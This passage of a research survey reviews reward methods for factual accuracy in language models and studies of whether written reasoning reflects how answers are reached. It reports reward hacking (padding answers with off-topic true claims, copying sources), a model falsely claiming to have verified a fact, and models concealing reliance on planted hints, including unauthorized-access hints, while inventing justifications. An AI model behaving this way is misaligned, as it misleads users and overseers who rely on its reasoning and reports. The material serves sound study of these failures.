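The method assumes that models mostly make errors about things they know. To test this, Hu and colleagues took Qwen3-4B-Instruct's wrong answers to a sample of 2,500 problems and had a stronger model find the first error in each. If the error was factual, they asked Qwen about that fact in a separate question. In about 68% of the failures, Qwen answered the separate question correctly, so its earlier reasoning had probably misled it. Only 11% of the failures came from missing knowledge. After training, failures on facts the model got right when asked separately fell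 from 22.8% to 16.9% of all problems.

The problems came from a dataset that Hu and colleagues also use for mathematics training, and mathematics requires few obscure facts. On questions about little-known birthdays, missing knowledge would surely cause a larger share of the errors. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy there, because outputs that share a misconception are consistent but wrong.

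SSC-GRPO improved only slightly on plain GRPO, by 1.3 to 1.6 points on HaluEval and 0.9 to 2.6 points on TruthfulQA across three models, and training took about 45% longer. The base model's judgments agreed with GPT-4.1's in 75% of cases and the instruction-tuned model's in 85%, but between a quarter and a third of the contradictions they reported were mistaken. Each judgment changes the update only slightly, which limits both the harm from mistaken judgments and the benefit from correct ones.

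### Grading all the reasoning, a summary or none of it

The methods above differ in how they grade the reasoning. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues varied how much of the reasoning was graded. In one version of their training, a judge model split the full reasoning text into claims and checked each one. In another, the judge checked only the answer. In a third, the model being trained summarized its reasoning after finishing it, and the judge checked the summary.

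Grading the full text was expensive. It improved performance on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, but worsened performance on LongFact, which asks for long answers from memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge treated tentative or self-corrected steps as final claims.

Reasoning often needs steps that turn out to be false. A model might write "Perhaps Mozart died in 1790", then note that he was still composing in 1791 and correct the date. The guess was false, but it led to the right answer. A checker that judges one sentence at a time will probably mark the guess as contradicted, and training will then make the model less likely to write down a guess and test it. Proof by contradiction has the same problem, because it starts from a false assumption.

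In their later experiments, Wang and colleagues chose to grade the summary, which leaves out the abandoned guesses. Their results give weaker support for this method than that choice suggests. The table gives percentages before training, after training that graded only the answer, and after training that graded both the answer and the summary.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | MiMo-7B-RL |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, responses with every claim supported | 47.1 / 82.4 / 79.4 | 35.0 / 82.3 / 79.4 |
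| LongFact, correct claims | 89.9 / 96.2 / 97.3 | 84.7 / 90.5 / 91.2 |
| FactScore (biographies), correct claims | 28.7 / 52.2 / 75.7 | 19.1 / 32.7 / 27.2 |
| TriviaQA, right answers | 33.7 / 41.2 / 45.4 | 36.5 / 43.3 / 45.9 |
| TriviaQA, wrong answers | 65.9 / 18.8 / 28.9 | 61.5 / 26.9 / 27.9 |

Grading only the answer produced most of the improvement. Adding the summary raised Qwen's share of correct claims on FactScore by 23.5 points but lowered MiMo's by 5.5. On TriviaQA, it led Qwen to attempt more questions, which raised right answers by 4.2 points and wrong answers by 10.1.

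The large gains on FACTS Grounding also come partly from responses making fewer claims. Qwen averaged 8.5 claims per response before training and fewer than five after either version of the training.

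## Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

A program can look for the one right answer to "When did Mozart die?", but "Tell me about Mozart" has many good answers, some much fuller than others. Because nobody can list in advance what a long answer should contain, a model can always avoid errors by making fewer claims, as Wang and colleagues' models did.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

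Automatic checkers therefore start from what the model wrote. A language model splits the answer into short claims, a search finds documents about each one, and a model judges whether the documents support it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares three widely used checkers. FActScore extracts claims in a way that suits only biographies. SAFE handles other subjects, clarifies vague references and discards claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence, but does not check relevance.

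For long answers, the hallucination rate usually means the share of claims that the checker could not support, which includes true claims for which the search found nothing. Amatya and colleagues labeled 300 claims by hand to test VeriScore. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points. Rates from different checkers are therefore not comparable.

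### Long answers from R1 and QwQ

In the Meta paper *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to compare two reasoning models with ordinary ones on six sets of questions that call for long answers.

| Model | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
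| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

On average, R1's hallucination rate was 10 points higher than V3's, and QwQ's was 13 points higher than Qwen2.5's. QwQ also gave more supported facts than Qwen2.5, so its answers were more detailed but less accurate. R1 gave fewer supported facts than V3, as well as having a higher hallucination rate. R1 did better than V3 on trivia questions in Yao and colleagues' tests, but a trivia question requires only one fact. In a long answer, the model also determines how many facts to include, any of which could be wrong.

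GPT-4o, used as a judge of overall quality, nevertheless rated QwQ's answers above Qwen2.5's in 68% of cases and R1's above V3's in 55%. Using such a judge as the only reward could easily make hallucination worse.

### Meta's reward, term by term

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward that has three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,w$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims, and $T$ is the total number of claims. $w$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and of the judge's verdict. An output that does not separate its thoughts from its answer in the required format gets a reward of −1 instead.

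Scoring answers by the share of supported claims, $F/T$, would rank one safe fact above a detailed answer with a few mistakes. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also changes the ranking. The table leaves out the judge's term.

| Supported claims | $F/T$ | Reward, $\lambda=0$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.01$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
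| 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.27 |

An answer with a single safe fact now scores far lower than the answer with 45 of 50 claims supported. An answer with nine safe facts still scores higher than that answer when $\lambda$ is 0 and about the same when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The fuller answer scores clearly higher than the nine facts only with the larger weight on detail.

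The first term also determines when another claim is worth adding. If the new claim has a probability $p$ of being supported, it raises the expected score when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1},\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{F}{T+1}.$$

Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the answer's current score. With 45 of 50 claims supported, a new claim has to be more than 88% likely to pass. With 5 of 19 supported, the threshold is only 25%, so adding a claim that is probably false can still increase the expected reward. An answer that makes no claims, such as "I don't know who that is", gets 0 from this term, the lowest possible value. The term therefore never favors abstaining, unlike the three-way rewards that favor it over a mistake.

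A model that knows little about a topic can also write about a related one instead. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. An answer like this can score well on both accuracy and detail.

The judge's term is meant to prevent this, but its weight in Meta's main model is only 0.1. If the answer about immigration law had 45 of 50 claims supported, it would get 0.88 from the first term. A real attempt at a biography of Wildes with 8 of 15 claims supported would get 0.50, or 0.60 with the judge's bonus. The bonus can therefore change which of two similarly accurate answers scores higher, but it can't lift an inaccurate answer about Wildes above a much more accurate one about immigration law.

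### What the training changed

Meta's researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 of its own answers, choosing the most accurate of ten samples for each question. They then trained it with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 further questions. VeriScore normally takes two minutes per answer, but they reduced this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel on 32 processors. For comparison, they tried direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers collected beforehand. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

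| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, first term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, first term and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, first term and judge (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three terms ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
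| GRPO, all three terms ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model's hallucination rate was 23.1 points lower than the untrained model's, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Its answers also contained 23% more supported facts, so by these measures it did not become more accurate by saying less. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model named a founder and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model named no founder or staff but added the street address.

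The detail term did not contribute to this result, because the main model's $\lambda$ is 0. Even the first term alone increased the number of supported facts, so the feared collapse into one safe fact did not happen in these runs, but the model did change the subject. Adding the detail term without the judge gave the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate, and the researchers found that the model was padding its answers with true but less relevant statements. The judge's term reversed most of this despite its small weight.

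DPO almost matched the main model's accuracy, so the main reasons to sample new answers during training are better detail and relevance. All the factual scores come from versions of VeriScore, which also supplied the reward. The researchers used different models to check facts in training and in testing, but no people checked the results.

### A partial replication, and errors on short questions

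Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with about a tenth of the steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The reward hardly changed during this run, so these results are weak evidence of what the full training would do.

After fine-tuning on Meta's released data, the model answered many short questions from SimpleQA that it had previously declined.

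| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 5.4% | 53.0% | 41.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% |

Wrong answers more than tripled, and nearly all of the increase came from the fine-tuning. It probably taught the model to answer in detail, since Meta generated the examples with a prompt for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible. The reinforcement learning unsurprisingly did not reverse the increase, because the first term of its reward never rewards abstaining. Meta's six benchmarks contain no short questions of this kind, so they could not detect the increase.

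The replication also produced other answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model wrote that it had no information about him and then listed facts about garden designers in general. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. It is less clear whether the training made such padding more common. Removing irrelevant claims lowered accuracy on biographies by 4 points for the trained model and 7 for the untrained model. On more general questions, it lowered accuracy by 15 points for the trained model and 13 for the untrained model.

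A model that has documents to work from can also exploit the checker by copying from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking, since a copied sentence agrees with its source whether or not it helps the reader. It also cites a study of search assistants in which more precise citations came with more copying and lower perceived usefulness.

### All or nothing for the whole answer

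*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces claim counting with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A checking model compares the whole response with web documents collected beforehand. The reward is 1 if the checking model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. A claim that the documents do not mention does not lower the reward.

The answer with one supported claim therefore gets 1, and the answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 gets 0 if the documents contradict any of the other five. Suppose each claim independently has a 98% chance of passing. An answer with ten claims then gets 1 82% of the time, and an answer with fifty does so 36% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise the expected reward, so on its own this reward favors short answers even more strongly than Meta's.

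Only the penalty for moving away from the original model preserves detail. When the researchers set this penalty too low in one test, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty restored the detail. Wang and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward for long answers, which is consistent with the drop in the number of claims their models made.

With a suitable penalty, the method removed many false claims with almost no drop in the number of true ones. Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, with correct claims falling from 8.8 to 8.6 and incorrect claims from about 21 to 5. These counts don't measure whether the correct claims became vaguer, since "was a lawyer" counts as much as an exact date of birth. But GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers to general requests about as highly as before, with a win rate of 53.9%, down from 54.7%.

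A version rewarded for its share of supported claims, as measured by VeriScore, did worse on those requests, at 42.2%. Its hallucination rate on biographies was 51.7%, compared with 45.8% for the binary reward and 76.2% before training. However, this version appears to lack the judge's term that Meta added to prevent irrelevant answers. Using only a judge's quality rating as the reward raised the average hallucination rate on long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

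On short questions, the binary reward is 1 for a right answer or "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that maximized this reward would abstain whenever it was less than certain. But the reward doesn't favor abstaining on questions the model always gets right, and the penalty for moving away from the original model limits how much it learns to abstain on the rest. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results when the prompt allowed abstentions.

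| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | None | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| | Binary reward | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | None | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| | Binary reward | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Errors fell on both tests because the model abstained instead, and it also abstained on a few questions it had previously answered correctly. It had not lost the facts, since its accuracy when the prompt required an answer was slightly higher than before training, at 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA.

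Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, retrained four models with each kind of reward. They measured the harmonic mean of accuracy and detail, averaged over five sets of questions that call for long answers. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and 68.1 with the binary one. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.2 and 65.8 respectively. Fewer errors and less detail can cancel out in this score, so Qwen3-8B's answers may still have changed, but the result suggests that neither reward reliably improves both accuracy and detail.

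### Rewarding facts the model already has

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a method from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a reward that directly penalizes omissions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a checklist for each training question from the model's own knowledge. They sample eight answers from the pretrained model, split them into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and minor points, they keep about ten supported facts per question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true.

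No searches are then needed during reinforcement learning. The reward combines three scores:

- Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly.
- Precision is the share stated correctly out of those the answer either states correctly or contradicts.
- Truthfulness is the small model's average estimate over all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist.

If an answer gets six of ten checklist facts right, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 60% and its precision is 86%. An answer that states just one checklist fact, and gets it right, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%. The reward also includes terms for format, length and general quality.

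Changing the reward weights shows how easily answers lose detail when the reward is for factual accuracy alone. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, whose questions are based on Wikipedia articles. Detail here means progress toward a target of 32 supported claims.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | Claims supported | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.5% | 66.1% |
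| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (chosen version) | 55.2% | 68.1% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% |

Rewarding only truthfulness produced the most accurate answers but cut detail by almost half. The chosen version was 17 points less accurate but gave slightly more detail than the model did before training.

A bonus for the number of claims can also protect detail. When Li and colleagues trained a distilled model with FActScore plus this bonus as the reward, it reached 56.8% supported claims and 61.6% detail. Their checklist method did modestly better on both, at 59.7% and 66.3%. The checklist's main practical advantage is speed, since scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore.

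By design, the method teaches the model no new facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on what the model learned in pretraining could also reinforce its mistakes, although checking the claims against Wikipedia should reduce this risk.

### The thoughts go unchecked

Training changes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, but Meta's checker evaluates only the answer. In the Bellevue Hospital example, the trained model's reasoning includes the address and a claim that it should be correct "as I've verified it before". The model had no search tool and had verified nothing. If the answer scores well, training makes the whole output more likely, including the false claim of verification.

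Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not train a version without reasoning text, so it is unclear how much the thoughts contributed to the improvement. Li and colleagues provide a partial comparison by applying Baidu's method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answers without thinking first. On LongWiki, the share of supported claims rose from 54.8% to 58.0%, and detail rose from 54.8% to 70.8%. A factuality reward can therefore work without written thoughts, though this does not show whether thoughts would have helped that model further. When a model does think first, Baidu's factual rewards also apply only to the answer.

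Luo and colleagues did check the thoughts, but they used the results for supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They used VeriScore to label each reasoning step reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 rewrite the answer using only the reliable steps. Models fine-tuned on these examples learned to write the labels themselves. Qwen3-14B's combined score for accuracy and detail rose from 67.5 to 73.1. Its answers became 61% shorter but its thoughts only 3% shorter, so the model still wrote down doubtful ideas in its thoughts but left more of them out of the answer.

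## False reasoning behind correct answers

Meta's and Baidu's factuality rewards checked only the answer, so false statements could survive in the reasoning. If these statements cause false answers, removing them also helps people who read only the answer. But the model may rely only partly on the reasoning it writes. When the model doesn't rely on a step, an error there does little harm to the answer, but the written reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached that answer.

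### Repeated flaws and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues looked for two faults in the reasoning behind wrong answers to factual questions. One is flaw repetition, in which the model restates the same faulty line of thought in slightly different words. For example, when they asked DeepMath-Zero what Daemon Targaryen says about living in fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, it repeated variations of one false quotation until it ran out of space, and never answered.

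In a think-answer mismatch, the answer differs from the conclusion of the reasoning. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled hesitantly on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and then named Fred Hager in its answer. The dataset also gives Keppard, so by its standard the reasoning was right and the answer wrong. (The famous band of that name was Jelly Roll Morton's, so the dataset may be wrong too.)

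Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged how often each fault occurred. The table gives percentages of each model's wrong outputs.

| Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (GLM-4-Z1-32B) | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DeepMath-Zero) | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
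| Distillation alone (R1-Distill-Qwen) | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

This comparison includes only one model per training method, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the distilled model has 7 or 32 billion parameters. DeepMath-Zero failed about 66% of the TriviaQA questions, so the two faults together affected at most about 12% of all questions. Even if the model would have answered all of those questions correctly without the faults, they could explain at most about 12 of the 20 percentage points of accuracy it lost in training.

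In most wrong outputs, the judge found neither fault, so the usual failure was a wrong answer that agreed with the reasoning before it. This is consistent with false steps causing false answers, but also with a mistaken belief producing both. The sample contains no correct answers, so it can't show how often false reasoning precedes them.

### Comparing thoughts and answers about a picture

Models that read images allow a more direct comparison, because the reasoning and the answer can both be checked against the same picture. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used CHAIR, a measure that counts objects that a text mentions but the image does not contain. Invented objects were more common in the reasoning than in the answers, even after training meant to reduce them. They appeared in the answer only when the reasoning also contained some.

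Part of the gap may come from length, because one version of CHAIR counts the share of texts with at least one invented object. If 2% of the objects a model mentions are invented, a text that mentions five objects has a 10% chance of including an invented one, and a text that mentions twenty has a 33% chance. Length does not explain why clean reasoning went with clean answers, though.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, found an even closer link in the model R1-Onevision-7B. When it described images, the hallucination rates of its reasoning and its answers had a correlation above 0.96. They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. While writing the answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image and most of it to its own reasoning, so it seems to have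 based its descriptions more on the reasoning than on the image.

A correlation could still have a common cause, such as a cluttered picture that the model misreads twice. Changing the reasoning is a stronger test. Ma and colleagues found about five times as many hallucinations in associative steps, where the model speculates beyond what it can see. During these steps, they lowered the probability of words for which the image gave only diffuse support, and the hallucination rate fell by 30% without retraining.

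Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, which normally differ in both reasoning and answer. When Kong and colleagues used pairs that differed only in the answer, hallucination fell by about as much as with the usual pairs. The usual method therefore seems to correct mainly the answers.

Their own method adds a comparison between different reasoning for the same answer. It trains the model to make a good answer more likely after sound reasoning than after a damaged version, from which they removed the 20% of tokens most closely tied to the image. Across four models, the share of responses with invented objects fell from 31–37% to 19–24%, compared with 27–40% under the usual method. The new method also selected its good examples by searching through many lines of reasoning, so better data may account for some of the improvement.

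### Training on missing pictures

If false steps always harmed answers, rewarding a model for reasoning about pictures it cannot see should make it worse. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems. One run replaced every diagram with a blank image, another used diagrams chosen at random from the dataset, and a third kept the diagrams but removed the problem text. The reward depended only on the final answer and the output format.

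They then tested the models on four sets of visual mathematics problems with the correct pictures and text. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Normal problems | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| No problem text | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Every kind of training improved both models. The larger model did best after training with random images, but the 0.7-point difference from normal training could be due to chance. The smaller model gained about twice as much from normal problems as from damaged ones, so the correct images helped it.

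Zhang and colleagues explain that most outputs based on invented details are wrong, so training discourages them. The few that are right often contain sound reasoning about the text, and the reward reinforces both that reasoning and the invented details. Consistent with this explanation, normal training improved the larger model by 5.0 points on questions that put most of the information in words, but only 1.7 points on questions that rely mainly on the picture.

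Models trained on damaged problems were also no better than normally trained models at answering damaged test problems. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned to reason in general rather than to imitate the invented content. But the comparison measures only accuracy, and a model could become more accurate while inventing more details that its answers do not depend on.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on visual questions but could make the accompanying reasoning less reliable. Training on deliberately misleading examples made the models more robust but did not by itself prevent this decline. When the researchers inserted incorrect reasoning, accuracy fell substantially in open models and much less in closed commercial ones. Written reasoning can therefore affect the answer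 even in models whose reasoning is a poor record of how they reached it.

### Altering the reasoning midway

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether a false step leads to a false answer by inserting one. They took nine open models' reasoning on 600 mathematics problems that all the models had solved, cut it off at one of five points, and altered it. Then they let the same model continue eight times, and counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated train of thought.

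The models nearly always recovered, and the results were similar on science and logic problems. In one case, the inserted statement was a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Even after five wrong steps in a row, the two strongest models solved more than 99% of the problems.

Recovering from the inserted text made the reasoning longer. An invented fact lengthened it by 11% to 21% in seven of the nine models, and the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by more than 50% in all nine. Expressions of doubt also became more common immediately after the insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences, which shows that the models were processing the inserted text.

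The most harmful change was having another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, which introduced no error but caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. After paraphrasing, 7.6% of later sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in unaltered reasoning. The paraphrase seems to have removed the hesitations, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Adding the word "Wait" after an early alteration raised recovery on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration was unrelated text, but only by about one point when it was a false fact.

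In another test, the researchers altered reasoning that one model had started, then had a different model finish it. The strong model QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued the work of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The small model recovered in 67% of cases when it continued QwQ-32B's work, barely more than its 65% when continuing its own. The ability of the model that finished the reasoning mattered much more than the quality of the text it started from, although most of the reasoning was still unwritten when it took over.

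These results probably overstate how well models recover from factual hallucinations. The researchers used only problems that every model could solve. A mathematics problem also usually contains the information needed to detect a false step, whereas a question about when Mozart died contains nothing that would reveal a wrong year. In addition, a different model wrote the inserted errors, so they were not mistakes the tested models tended to make. A model that has wrongly learned that Mozart died in 1790 has little basis for correcting that date after writing it.

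### Silent corrections

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) examined how a model moves from flawed reasoning to its answer. For each of 7,186 problems, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, then placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning. They called the result faithful if it met two conditions. First, the reasoning and the answer had to agree, or the model had to point out the flaw that made it change course. Second, the inserted argument had to change the conclusion of the model's further reasoning or its answer.

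Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Often the model made a silent correction, in which its written reasoning led to a wrong answer but it gave a different one without explaining why. Faithful results were most common in legal questions (70%) and rarest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%), where a local error has to be fixed to finish the problem. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness.

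Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful results from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning alone left MiMo at 59%, about the same as its pretrained version.

However, the definition also counts some good behavior as unfaithful. If a model openly identifies the inserted flaw and returns to its original reasoning and answer, neither conclusion has changed, so it fails the second condition. The models that recovered best in von Recum and colleagues' tests would often fail this condition. Part of the drop after reinforcement learning could therefore come from models getting better at rejecting bad arguments. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because most failures across the 12 models came from contradictions within the output.

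### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can also mislead by what it leaves out. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Some were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A, or hidden metadata containing the answer. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint influenced the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

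Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome rewards on hard mathematics and programming problems. It expected a model that needed its reasoning more to report that reasoning more faithfully. The rate at which the model mentioned hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but leveled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

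In another experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often invented a justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a medical question asks what increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct and never mentions the hint. The wrong answer came from the hint, and the model made the false claims about fish to support it, so a fact checker that penalized those claims would not address the model's reliance on the hint.

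Anthropic acknowledges that its questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning, and that a model solving harder ones may have to reveal more of its reasoning. Some of its hints also suggested the correct answer. *CRoS* (2026), which introduces a reward for reasoning that affects the answer, uses a stricter test. It uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and every hint suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the switch is therefore unlikely to be a chance guess or the model's own mistake.

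Even when a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint, its answer may not, so a person who reads only the answer can miss it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the rates were 97.8% and 5.3%. These rates depend on the method of judging. Two automatic methods gave overall acknowledgment rates of 69.7% and 82.6% in the same study, so comparisons with Anthropic's figures are unreliable. All such tests are also limited because researchers have no separate way to see a model's real internal process and compare the text with it, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) pointed out.

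### Does the answer need the text?

One way around this is to measure how much the answer changes when the text is missing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $T$ is the full length, the causal importance of the reasoning is

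$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer's probability is 90% before the reasoning starts and stays there, CIR is 0 and the text made no difference. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the rest, CIR is about 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms).

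A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is complete enough to follow. The researchers remove the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning is sufficient if the other model reaches the same answer both times.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On matrix puzzles, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

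They then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this version was about 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. The reasoning text was therefore largely a by-product on some tasks but helped the model answer correctly on others, even though the starting model and the training method were the same.

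Two changes to training made the reasoning matter more. The first was to fine-tune the model on 64 explanations written by o3-mini before reinforcement learning. The researchers tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the fine-tuning, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose. The second change was to add either measure to the outcome reward. This generally raised both measures without lowering accuracy, but it did not reliably help on tasks where the model had almost never been right. A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained after the researchers removed restatements of the question.

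### What this means for rewarding the reasoning

Yu and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence that neither account holds in every case, because it measures how much worse the model does without its written reasoning. Reasoning probably matters most when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can't produce in one step. For image descriptions, changing the reasoning reduced hallucination, which also supports the view that false steps cause false answers. For multiple-choice questions with planted hints, much of the reasoning seems to justify an answer the model had already chosen.

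When false steps cause false answers, a step reward helps even people who never see the reasoning. The most important steps to check are the ones the answer uses, and Gui and colleagues' method assigns credit on that basis. They found that the method's improvement in reasoning carried over to two mathematics tests outside the training data. But the reward should allow the model to express doubt. Von Recum and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment suggests that a checker that favors confident statements could remove the hesitation that helps a model catch its errors.

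When a model's written reasoning doesn't produce its answer, rewarding the reasoning may make it more persuasive without making the answer more accurate. Pan and colleagues warn that reward models give high scores to plausible explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer, because reward models cannot detect what caused the answer. Han and colleagues found a similar weakness in a publicly available reward for step-by-step reasoning. It gave outputs from four distilled models an average score of 0.63 when the reasoning and answer were consistent and 0.67 when they were not.

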